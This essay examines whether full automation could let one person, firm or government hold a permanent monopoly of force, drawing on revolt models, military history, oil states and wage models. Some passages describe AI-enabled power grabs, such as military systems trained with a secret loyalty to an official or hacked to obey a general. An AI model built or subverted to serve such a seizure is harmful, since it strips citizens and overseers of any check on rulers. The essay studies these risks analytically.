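# Could a monopoly of AI-driven automation become a permanent monopoly of force?

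## The scenario and the argument for permanence

An AI-enabled monopoly of force is a hypothetical outcome of advanced automation in which one person, company or government commands machines that do all the productive work and all the fighting in a territory, and so rules without needing anyone else's labour or consent. Economists, AI researchers and essayists have argued about versions of it for more than a decade, and some of them claim that such rule would never end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI "has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships". The argument for permanence requires a chain of claims about technology and politics, not just the existence of the machines, and a person can accept several of these claims and still reject the conclusion.

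### One owner and a population with nothing to sell

Noah Smith (2014) gave an early version of this scenario in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, another version of which ran in Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. A gun is cheap and a farmer can learn to use it in a couple of weeks, so for some centuries armies won by motivating large numbers of ordinary people, which gave those people some power. Smith argues that this advantage will disappear once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale. He imagines rich "Robot Lords" living in gated enclaves with robot servants and guards. Everyone else lives outside and cannot even fall back on subsistence farming, because robots guard the farms and mines too. In this scenario the rich no longer need the rest of the population, and Smith finds it more frightening that they no longer fear it.

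If there is only one lord, that owner's robots plough the fields, dig the ore, run the factories and build more robots. Others patrol the fences and break up crowds. A carpenter in the nearest town still has her skills, but nobody will pay for them, since a machine does the job for less. She can't put pressure on the owner by striking, because production doesn't need her, or by refusing to pay tax, because she has no income to tax. There are no human soldiers she could persuade to change sides. She depends on the owner even for food.

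The scenario settles who holds power but not how everyone else lives, and they may live very well. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. The worry in the post is that after automation, most people would have only kindness to rely on. In its version of the scenario, about ten thousand owners trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar break in economic terms, in which production and military power stop depending on the size of a country's population, so elites lose their reason to pay for things like public education. He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study.

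All these scenarios depend on full automation, a state of technology in which machines do every task, including physical work and fighting, at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cost matters as much as skill because a person can undercut a better machine by accepting a lower wage, but only down to what it costs to stay alive. One commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* expects that machines will eventually do anything a human can do for well below that amount. If there are enough such machines, people won't be able to live on a wage low enough to compete with them.

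Nobody has achieved full automation as of October 2026. Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, takes it as a premise that he says he cannot prove, and sets his story in 2036, "likely earlier". Automating physical work looks further off than automating cognitive work. In January 2025, Carvalho described AI as automating cognitive tasks and named general-purpose mobile robots as the missing physical equivalent. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in robots and other physical systems, notes that industrial robots have taken over many manufacturing jobs, but treats the automation of all physical labour as something that human-level general AI could bring. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance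 that it would automate all occupations by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap mostly reflects their wording. The survey also predates the systems of 2026, and its dates may be much too late.

### A monopoly of force without the word "legitimate"

The scenario is close to the standard definition of a state. Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state as the human community that, within a given territory, successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate", without judging whether that belief was right, and he named tradition, a leader's charisma and legality as the three grounds for it.

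According to Weber, a ruler has reason to care what people believe partly because he depends on his own staff. Organised rule needs people who carry out orders, and it needs material means such as weapons and supplies. The staff obey partly because they accept the ruler's right to command, and partly for pay and honour, which they fear losing. Rulers have long tried to reduce their staff's power by taking control of the material means. A lord who equips his army from his own armouries, for example, shares less power than one whose nobles bring their own weapons. Robot soldiers would nearly complete that process, because weapons would no longer need soldiers to operate them and the ruler would have hardly anyone left to persuade, pay or honour.

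The scenario therefore drops the word "legitimate". A monopoly of force is a position in which one actor can defeat or prevent all armed resistance in a territory, whether or not anyone accepts its rule as rightful. Unlike Weber's definition, this one depends on the ruler's ability to win rather than on people's beliefs. A country whose citizens keep millions of rifles can have a state in Weber's sense, so long as people look to the state for the right to use them, but it has a monopoly of force only if the ruler could overcome any armed resistance. Legitimacy would still be useful to an owner of robots, since willing obedience is cheaper than patrols, and most rulers would like to have it. The scenario requires only that the owner could rule without it.

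### Owning, controlling, producing, fighting

Smith's Robot Lords own their machines, command them, live off them and hold the weapons, and the essay has no need to pull these apart. The argument for permanence does. An owner is whoever holds legal title to the machines. A controller is whoever the machines in fact obey, with or without legal title. A monopoly of automation is control by one actor of all the AI systems and robots that matter for production, and it can exist without a monopoly of force, or the other way round. (In all of this the controller is a person or a group of people. An AI that ruled in its own right, even as the benevolent dictator that *All Watched Over* (2026) describes, would be a different scenario.)

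A firm that owned every factory robot in a country but had no weapons would have a monopoly of automation, but it would depend on someone else's police to keep it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in his replies to *The benevolence of the butcher* that capital does not physically empower capitalists, who hold title and expect law enforcement to back it. The firm would still have some leverage. Carvalho thinks that large enough AI companies could mount something like a strike against a whole country by denying it critical applications, and an army that gets its spare parts from a single supplier would have to take that threat seriously. The firm could also convert a tractor factory to make tanks if it had enough time and the government didn't notice.

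Conversely, a general could hold a monopoly of force without owning the state's armed robots or controlling any factories, as long as the robots obeyed him. 80,000 Hours lists several ways this could happen: developers might train military systems to obey an official instead of the law, or build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack them. The general would soon need factories, but if he seized automated ones, he would only have to get the machines to accept his orders, whereas at an ordinary factory he would have to get the workers to come back. Borretti compares such machines to bees, which go straight back to work after the state takes their honey.

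Whom the machines obey depends on how they were set up. Borretti and *The benevolence of the butcher* both dismiss shares as pieces of paper, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Borretti's story, the state changes the entries in a property register, and the AI managers take instructions from a new board of generals and members of Congress. The old shareholders lose because the machines follow legal title, which the state can rewrite. In the LessWrong discussion, the machines obey only the person who holds a password or key, and changing the register has no effect on that. Expropriation is therefore easy in the first case and perhaps impossible in the second, even though the technology and the property law are the same.

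The remaining case is a state with many AI firms and one army. Hundreds of companies own the productive machines, and millions of people own shares in those companies, so nobody has a monopoly of automation. But all the army's robots are under one command, so there is a monopoly of force. If the public accepts it, it is also legitimate in Weber's sense. Anyone who captures that command can dictate to every firm and shareholder in the country.

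| Case | Owner | Controller | Monopoly of automation | Monopoly of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with every factory robot and no weapons | The firm | The firm, while the state backs its title | Yes | No |
| General with the state's armed robots | The state | The general | No | Yes, if no other force can stop him |
| State with many AI firms and one army | Many firms; the state for the army's robots | Many firms; the army's command | No | Yes |
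| The full scenario | One owner | The same owner | Yes | Yes |

### The argument in six premises

With those terms in place, the case for a permanent monopoly runs as follows.

1. Full automation removes the leverage of labour.
2. Machines replace soldiers and police.
3. Control of the machines can reach one actor.
4. That actor keeps command against the state and all other claimants.
5. Nothing inside the territory ends the monopoly.
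6. Nothing outside the territory ends it.

So the monopoly is permanent.

Premises 1 and 2 together remove human leverage, the power people have over rulers because they can revolt or withhold work, taxes, obedience or military service. Either premise could hold without the other. A country could automate its army and still depend on human engineers, or automate its whole economy and keep weapons in human hands by law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence by small steps, explains why the army needs its own premise. A government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the people it recruits them from, because those forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The people can also revolt as a last resort. Automated forces and AI surveillance would weaken both restraints.

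Premise 3 requires a single actor, or a group that reliably acts as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this as the extreme case, in which one country, company or even person holds almost all global power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts five companies in control of the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. That is an oligopoly, and five rivals can check one another in ways that subjects cannot check a single ruler. According to 80,000 Hours, the five might be reduced to one by a feedback loop in which the first developer to automate AI research pulls away from the others.

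Premise 4 fails in the way that matters to the argument only if the struggle ends with nobody able to overpower the rest. If the state takes the machines away from the firm, the firm loses, but the same argument then applies to the state. Christiano doubts that a company could build a private robot army, since governments have both the right and the motive to stop it; if Elon Musk started building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, the federal government would get involved. That seems right, but it counts only against a private ruler. Another participant in the same discussion worries much more about a head of state or a clique of officers who inherit an army that an earlier administration has already automated.

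The earlier premises explain how the monopoly arises. The claim that it would be permanent rests on premises 5 and 6, which get the least argument. Smith concludes that rule by the few who control the robots would last "Forever", because robot-enforced tyranny would survive any shift in popular opinion. Perhaps it would, but rulers also die, fall out with their deputies, lose control of their equipment and lose wars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A further question is whether "permanent" should mean lock-in or only a very low hazard rate (a small chance each year that the regime falls).

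On premise 6, Christiano adds that owners who merely withdrew from society would also have to hold all the natural resources, or the rest of the world would build its own advanced AI later. Smith's scenario happens to meet this condition, since the robots at the mines keep people from building their own advanced AI as well as keeping them poor. But robots at every mine in one country would not control the mines in other countries, so the monopolist needs worldwide reach, or neighbours who cannot or will not interfere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the leading country or company could gain that reach by using a temporary advantage to seize sources of power that nobody has exploited yet.

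Because the argument depends on six premises, it can also be doubtful even when each premise is likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). At 95 per cent each, the result is about 74 per cent. These figures are less reassuring than they may look, because a monopoly that fell after two hundred years would disprove the claim of permanence without helping the people who had lived under it.

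### Which premises distributed ownership targets

One common answer to the scenario is distributed ownership, in which many people, firms or states hold legal title to AI and robots. It mainly challenges premise 3, since an economy with many owners who run their own machines has no monopoly of automation. Supporters can also use it against premise 4, because other owners are claimants with machines of their own, and against premise 6 when some of those owners are in other countries. It leaves premise 1 in place, since labour stays worthless, but people who own machines can withhold those instead.

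It does nothing by itself about premise 2, as the state with many firms and one army shows. Distributed control of force, in which no single actor can direct enough armed machines to overpower the rest, would help there. Sam Altman has proposed paying all Americans an income from a shared fund of company equity. *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that if a handful of people keep access to the AI, they can stop honouring the shares. The post suggests giving each citizen a share of control over the machines, such as a piece of a cryptographic key required for every order. It acknowledges that it has no way to keep any one person from freezing the country while still giving real power to thousands or millions acting together. Christiano would rather have the state tax or own the capital and have voters control the state. He concedes that this relies more on formal checks over the army,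 because the possibility of a coup or revolution, which now serves as a rough safeguard, would be much weaker.

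## Why rulers have needed the people they rule

According to the first two premises of the argument for permanence, machines remove people's leverage over their rulers. How much people would lose depends on how strong that leverage was and where it came from.

### Taxes, work, soldiers and revolt

Rulers could send armed men to seize grain, but that was expensive and people hid what they had, so asking was often cheaper. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) reviews an old argument that European rulers raised more revenue when they sought an assembly's consent than when they imposed a tax without it. Citizens were more willing to pay and to lend if the assembly also had a say in spending.

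Workers have leverage when they are hard to replace at short notice. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, the Shah could use soldiers to guard the oilfields but hardly to run them. The strike cut off much of his income, and he left the country within a few months.

Military service gave some leverage to people who had little else to offer. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reprints the abstract of a theoretical paper by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, which starts from the change from mercenaries to conscripts in the late 18th century. After that change, governments needed ordinary people to accept fighting and endure war. According to the paper, elites responded by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and promoting a common national identity. Promoting a national identity is hardly a concession, since it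 changes what people want. Onorato and colleagues give examples of rights that came with mobilisation. The French soldiers of the 1790s fought just after the nobles had lost their privileges, and a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War. They add that the rights need not be democratic, since the Chinese communists who fought in the 1940s had land reform rather than elections.

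Revolt is the last resort, and the threat of it can work even if no one revolts. It is also the only one of the four that economists have expressed as a simple formula.

### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, start with a rich elite that rules a poor majority. The poor can threaten revolution, and the threat may force the elite to give them the vote. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, works through a basic version. The elite takes a share *t* of national income and the citizens live on the rest, 1 − *t*. If they revolt, they always win and the elite gets nothing, but the fighting permanently destroys a share *m* of the country's output. The citizens then divide 1 − *m* among themselves. So a revolt pays when 1 − *m* is greater than 1 − *t*, or more simply when

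*t* > *m*.

The number of citizens doesn't affect the comparison because the same people divide the income in both cases. Their patience doesn't affect it either, because both incomes last forever.

Robot soldiers make it unreasonable to assume that a revolt always wins. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *p* and that a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing. It then pays when

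*p*(1 − *m*) > 1 − *t*.

Suppose an elite receives 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 30% of output. The citizens have 40% now and would have 70% if they won, so they should revolt if their chance of winning is above 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If the elite takes 95%, the citizens have only 5% to lose, and a chance of about 7% is enough.

Full automation would probably raise the elite's share of income, *t*, since wages would fall and the income would go to whoever owns the machines. This alone makes revolt more attractive. Robot forces lower the citizens' chance of winning, *p*, but the argument for permanence requires *p* to fall far enough that revolt is no longer worthwhile. Even a large fall may not be enough: if *p* dropped from 60% to 10% while *t* rose from 60% to 95%, revolt would be worthwhile both before and after.

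But the 7% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the worst outcome is having no income. Failed rebels also go to prison or die, and rulers punish their families. If this added punishment is as bad as losing a share *c* of national output, a revolt is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (1 − *t* + *c*)/(1 − *m* + *c*). The table keeps *m* at 0.3 and compares *c* = 0 with *c* = 0.5.

| Share the elite takes | Chance of success needed, no extra punishment | Chance needed, heavy punishment (*c* = 0.5) |
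|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 75% |
| 80% | 29% | 58% |
| 95% | 7% | 46% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 43% |

With heavy punishment, citizens need at least about a 42% chance of winning for revolt to be worthwhile, however little they have. An owner who could credibly threaten reprisals would therefore not need an invincible army. The threat means less to people who expect to starve anyway, which gives even a selfish owner a reason to feed them. Without the extra punishment, the owner must leave the citizens at least *p*(1 − *m*) of output to deter revolt. That share is 7% if they have a one in ten chance of winning and 0.7% if they have a one in a hundred chance. In a very rich automated economy, even 0.7% might be enough for a decent life.

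The owner could also try to change *m*. If he could make the factories useless to anyone else, even a revolt that was certain to succeed might win nothing worth having. But rebels who captured automated factories in working order would lose less output than rebels who had to rebuild a human workforce, so automation could raise or lower *m*.

All of this treats the citizens as one person. In practice each of them would rather stay at home while the others take the risk, because one more rebel barely changes the odds. Acemoglu lets the ability to organise vary over time. In most periods *m* equals 1, so nobody revolts, but occasionally it is lower and the threat is real. This explains why an elite might give people the vote instead of money: the vote turns their temporary advantage into a lasting one. The citizens know that the elite has no reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home,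 so a promise of transfers is worth little to them if threats are rare.

The elite can also repress the citizens, at some cost to itself. In Acemoglu's version, repression always works, and the elite chooses it whenever it costs less than paying the citizens or sharing power. Inequality makes repression more attractive, because a poor majority with the vote would tax a richer elite more heavily. Democracy appears only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the citizens have no reason to revolt if the elite's share is low, and the elite would rather fight than concede if its share is very high. Automation would make inequality greater and repression less costly, and in this model both changes make democracy less likely. This result is more pessimistic than the 7% figure, which leaves out the ruler's response.

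Acemoglu concludes that some evidence fits the model but much remains to be done. He points out that most transitions to democracy in 19th-century Europe and 20th-century Latin America happened amid unrest, and he mentions a study by Aidt and Jensen that compares European extensions of the suffrage with measures of revolutionary threat. In rival explanations, elites gave up power for their own reasons, for example to stop having to buy votes with favours, or to get a better-educated workforce. If those explanations are right, losing the threat of revolt would matter less than the model implies, though the second reason would also disappear once machines did the work.

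People who already have the vote are in a better position, but perhaps not a secure one. In a second model in Acemoglu's slides, based on his 2008 work with Robinson, the elite can spend money on informal power such as lobbying or hired force. Citizens have power from their numbers, plus a bonus if the country is a democracy. The elite spends just enough more under democracy to cancel the bonus, so it gets its way as often as before. It gets its way more often if each dollar buys more power, as it would with cheap robot guards. The result changes if democracy limits what the elite can buy, for example through a ban on private armies that someone could enforce.

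### Cheap weapons and costly ones

The formula includes *p* as a number without explaining it. Many writers have tried to explain both *p* and the ruler's need for soldiers by the weapons in use at the time.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for war. He argued that inequality tends to be lower where the ratio is high, because rulers have to make concessions to the people they arm. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that cheap, simple weapons such as rifles favour common people, while costly ones such as tanks, battleships and bombers favour despots. The atomic bomb was the costliest yet, and he feared a world of a few unconquerable states whose subjects had lost any power to revolt. This is close to the argument for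 a permanent monopoly of force, but with several rulers instead of one.

A state with a small professional army has a low participation ratio, but its subjects may still be able to afford rifles. Smith's argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* relies on both the ruler's need for soldiers and the price of weapons. He admits that tanks and bombers can already destroy infantry, but says they cost so much that guerrillas with AK-47s can still wear down a rich country, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also thinks that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over to stay in power. He argues that cheap autonomous drones would remove both limits, because the ruler would need no soldiers and rebels could no longer make victory too expensive.

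In a 2025 essay that Asia Times republished, Smith claimed that events had proved him right. He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that drones cause most of the daily casualties in Ukraine and that drone and artillery fire covers a zone 20 to 25 kilometres deep. But he also notes that people still pilot the drones, and that the supply of skilled operators limits how many can fly. The war therefore supports his claim that drones beat infantry, but it does not yet show that a commander can do without people, which is the claim that matters here.

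A small drone is cheap and fairly easy to use, so by Orwell's test it ought to help rebels, as the rifle did. But Smith expects war to depend more on capital and on knowing how to apply AI, which would favour whoever owns the factories and the best software. Whether that is right depends on which part of a good swarm costs the most. Rebels may be able to afford one if the main cost is the aircraft, but probably not if it is the AI system and the factories behind it.

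### The rise and fall of the mass army

Onorato and colleagues provide the best numbers on how technology changes a ruler's need for soldiers. They divided army size by population for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, which gives a figure very close to Andreski's ratio. Their main tests use the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year. In those cases, the army averaged 1.8% of the population in the 17th century, 1.6% in the 18th and 1.7% in the 19th. The share doubled to 3.4% in the 20th.

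They compared each country with itself before and after three dates. The first was 1789, because many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. They found no significant change after that date in army size or in the share of the population serving. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, wartime armies were larger by about two million men on average, and the share of the population serving rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles arrived, the share fell by 2.0 points.

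Their explanation is mostly about supplies. Before the railway, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched through. Trains made it possible to feed such an army, and the telegraph made it possible to command one. Precision weapons later let states deliver explosives from far away, so they needed fewer men. In a more direct test, every extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops.

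The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. States that wanted big armies might have built more railways, but the paper cites work showing that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways without laying more track. It has no similar check for missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. Leaving out both world wars also changes the results meaningfully, which isn't surprising because those wars account for most of the 20th-century jump.

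Still, the study supports the first step of the military argument, that technology can raise or lower the number of people a ruler needs. It offers less evidence on the second step, that military service leads to rights. The share of people in uniform was a little over one percentage point higher in democracies, but the study's interpretation is that people with rights are more willing to fight. That would mean rights lead to service, the reverse of soldiers winning concessions, though both could be true.

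Timing is a bigger problem for the second step. Great powers needed fewer soldiers after 1970, yet many dictatorships gave way to democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, so mass military service can't have been necessary for those transitions. But those dictatorships still depended on their people for work and taxes, and on human soldiers and police, so their fall is only partly reassuring about a ruler who could use robots instead.

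### Guns came long before votes

If cheap guns gave ordinary people power, they did so slowly. Smith himself writes in Asia Times that firearms were in wide use by the 1400s, but that armies did not grow from tens of thousands of men to hundreds of thousands until the 1600s. He attributes that growth to better tax collection and bank loans. Farmers carried the muskets, but most could not vote until the 19th or 20th century.

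In the meantime, guns helped kings a great deal. Onorato and colleagues describe recruiters who looked for men poor enough to accept miserable pay, and commanders who controlled them with severe punishments. Many of the soldiers were not subjects of the state they fought for. About half of the Dutch army in this period was foreign, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles late in the Thirty Years War. Even without machines, a ruler with money could avoid depending on his own people for soldiers. Except in Prussia, conscription that the rich could not buy their way out of became common only in the late 19th century.

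Infantry without guns also beat mounted nobles. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen on foot, armed mostly with pikes and clubs, defeated an army of French knights. Their weapons were cheap enough for peasants to own, but the townsmen also had guilds and militias that could bring thousands of men to the same field and keep them there.

Ancient Athens supports the same conclusion. The idea that fighting earns people rights dates back, according to Onorato and colleagues, to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a text of the 5th century BC. Its unknown author disliked democracy but granted that the poor had a claim to power because they rowed the warships. The city's heavy infantry, the hoplites, were mostly farmers who could afford their own armour, so they had property as well as numbers. The rowers had little property, but they were skilled and used to acting together as crews. Numbers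 alone evidently did not win the vote, since most of the people living in Athens, including women, slaves and resident foreigners, never got it.

The value of *p* depends on who has which weapons, but also on how well people are organised and how hard they are to replace. An owner of robots might therefore not need to outgun a whole population if he could keep people from organising and no longer needed any group's skills.

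### Rulers who live on oil

Smith compares a country that runs on robots to Saudi Arabia, where the government gets its money from natural resources instead of people's labour. Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a ruler stops needing taxpayers, and political scientists have argued about them for decades.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. He tested three possible reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also spend more on security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the changes in education and work that usually support democracy.

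Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They instead compared each country with itself over time, using data that for some measures go back to 1800, and found no evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. They also looked more closely at 53 countries that rely on resources. In only eight did democracy fall as resource income rose, while in 19 the two rose together and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

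Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides are partly right. They agree that there is no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s. No country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918, and a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the producers, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers.

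They also pointed out that the study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

The effect is smaller than the word "curse" suggests. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if the change begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because they average over democracies that oil doesn't affect. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run link between oil income per person and three measures of democracy and civil liberties. But Ross (2013), in a review of the research called *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that there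 is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. On balance, oil seems to have had a real but moderate effect since about 1980.

For automation, the timing of oil's effect matters more than its size. Oil did little for dictators while foreign companies took the profits, but it helped them once the money reached the government. If robots work like oil, productive machines would free a ruler from depending on his people only if he controlled the income from them.

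The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one way, because a ruler with oil money can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers, police, clerks and, as the Shah learned, oil workers. It may also overstate the danger in another way. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. A democracy that automated its economy while people still commanded its army and police might also remain a democracy.

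## What happens to bargaining power when human labour loses its value

The prediction that AI will make human labour worthless could mean that work will no longer pay enough to live on, that nobody will find paid work, or that everything would keep running even if everyone refused to work. The first two would be disasters for most households, but only the third would remove workers' leverage, because nobody would need their work.

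People can have bargaining power even when their work is unpaid. In October 1975, about nine in ten Icelandic women stopped work for a day, including unpaid housework and childcare. Schools and factories closed, and some fathers had to take their children to the office. Parliament passed an equal-rights law the next year.

Workers can also keep bargaining power when their pay is very low, because a wage reflects what one more worker adds, while a general strike removes what all the workers add together. If a city has far more people willing to collect rubbish than it needs, each collector earns little, but the city would still be in trouble within weeks if nobody would do the job. Poverty makes a strike harder to sustain, but poor workers whose labour is needed still have leverage that well-paid but dispensable workers lack.

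### Why a machine's price limits a wage

Suppose a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for $1, including electricity, repairs and its purchase price. No employer will keep paying the clerk much more than $1 for the same hour. If she needs $24 a day to live, or $3 an hour over an eight-hour day, she would have to work all 24 hours to earn it. Even if she worked twice as fast, her work would be worth only $2 an hour.

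The limit may take a while to apply. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) considers what happens when AI can suddenly do a new kind of work but few computers are available to run it. At first, computing power is so scarce that renting it costs as much as hiring the workers it could replace. Investors then build more of it, and rents and wages fall together until machines do all of that work.

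Wages may also settle at a high level. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that a person's wage will approach what the computing power needed to reproduce their work could earn elsewhere. If the computing power needed to do a clerk's work could earn $50 an hour in medical research, the clerk's wage would approach $50 an hour. Whether people will be poor therefore depends on how the price of that computing power compares with the price of food and housing.

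### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people will always have some work, however good the machines are. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in the work that requires it to give up the least. For example, a machine might be able to write 12 reports or bake 6 loaves in an hour, while a person can write one report or bake one loaf. The machine gives up two reports for every loaf it bakes and the person gives up only one, so the person should bake.

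But the loaf she bakes in an hour saves only ten minutes of machine time. If a machine-hour costs $1, her hour is worth about 17 cents. She has a job, as the theory predicts, but she can't live on the pay. If she goes on strike, her employer loses 17 cents an hour. And if supervising her costs 20 cents an hour, she won't be hired at all, because that is more than her work is worth. The simple version of the theory assumes there are no such costs.

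IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* accepts that people will have work as long as machines are better at some tasks than at others. Its concern is that people may be left with the badly paid work while the owners of the machines receive most of the gains. That seems the right reading of comparative advantage, which explains why people could still trade their labour but doesn't guarantee what they would be paid for it.

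### Wages can collapse before leverage does

Korinek and Suh provide the most detailed model of wages on the way to full automation. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each one needs. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and the level rises over time. Only people can do the tasks above it. Call the share of tasks that machines can do Φ, the amount of capital *K* and the amount of labour *L*, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

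*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do about 91% (10/11) of all tasks. Wages start to fall somewhat earlier. In one example, they rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. More capital delays the fall, so wages depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

They simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They don't discuss strikes, so the last column of the table is an inference from their equations.

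| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages | What a general strike would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise for ever | All output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | All output until year 20, then a shrinking share |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | All output until year 5, then a shrinking share |
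| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | All output |

The strikes are so powerful because Korinek and Suh assume that every task is essential, so output falls to zero if any one kind of task goes undone. A real economy could probably improvise for a while. Still, wages could plausibly collapse years before the economy can run without people.

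After full automation, output is proportional to *K* + *L*, so a general strike reduces it by a fraction *L*/(*K* + *L*). With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that is 9%. Capital in the simulated economy grows by about 18% a year, so after twenty years the same strike would reduce output by about 0.4%. Workers would still earn the same wage, but they would have lost nearly all their bargaining power.

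Two extensions of the model push wages in opposite directions. If machines also do the research that raises productivity, wages can grow without limit. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops and the wage settles at the return that is just high enough for savers to keep replacing worn-out machines. Korinek and Suh think both forces will matter but don't combine them. Their work therefore leaves open whether people end up rich or poor, though under full automation people are close to dispensable in both cases.

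Another limitation is that a single representative household in the model supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so nobody goes hungry when wages collapse. The model also assumes competitive markets, but an owner with a monopoly of automation might refuse to rent machines to anyone. Everyone else could then go on working for one another much as they do now, provided they had land and tools.

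### Priests, pianists and landlords

Some people would probably still prefer a human priest, judge or musician. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of it could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They also doubt that all of it would last, because human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and human priests may become hard to tell from robots.

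Restrepo is more optimistic about jobs. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people permanently. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks this could include much of what people do for a living today. But these jobs would give workers little leverage, because they are the ones whose loss would harm growth least, and a strike would do little harm to owners.

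A government could try to keep people necessary by banning machines from some essential work. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of a policy that maximises wage growth, the country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced. The government would be more tempted to repeal the ban every year as the lost output grew.

Land is a different kind of asset, since nobody can make more of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, puts the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise towards 100% only if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Even then, most small owners hold the wrong kind of land to benefit much. An ordinary American home is valuable mostly for the building and for being near other people, and the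 price of the median house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Rent also depends on someone enforcing the title, so a landlord has leverage over a robot owner only if the robot owner can't simply take the land.

### Who gets the income instead

Trammell and Patel mainly ask where income goes once wages stop mattering. Capital has historically received between 20 and 40% of national income in rich countries. They explain this by comparing capital to hammers, which become less useful when there aren't enough hands to swing them. Investment therefore lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which has limited how far ahead of everyone else the rich can get by saving. Robots that can work without people would remove this limit, and capital's share would approach 100%. Ownership is already very unequal. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares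 that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%.

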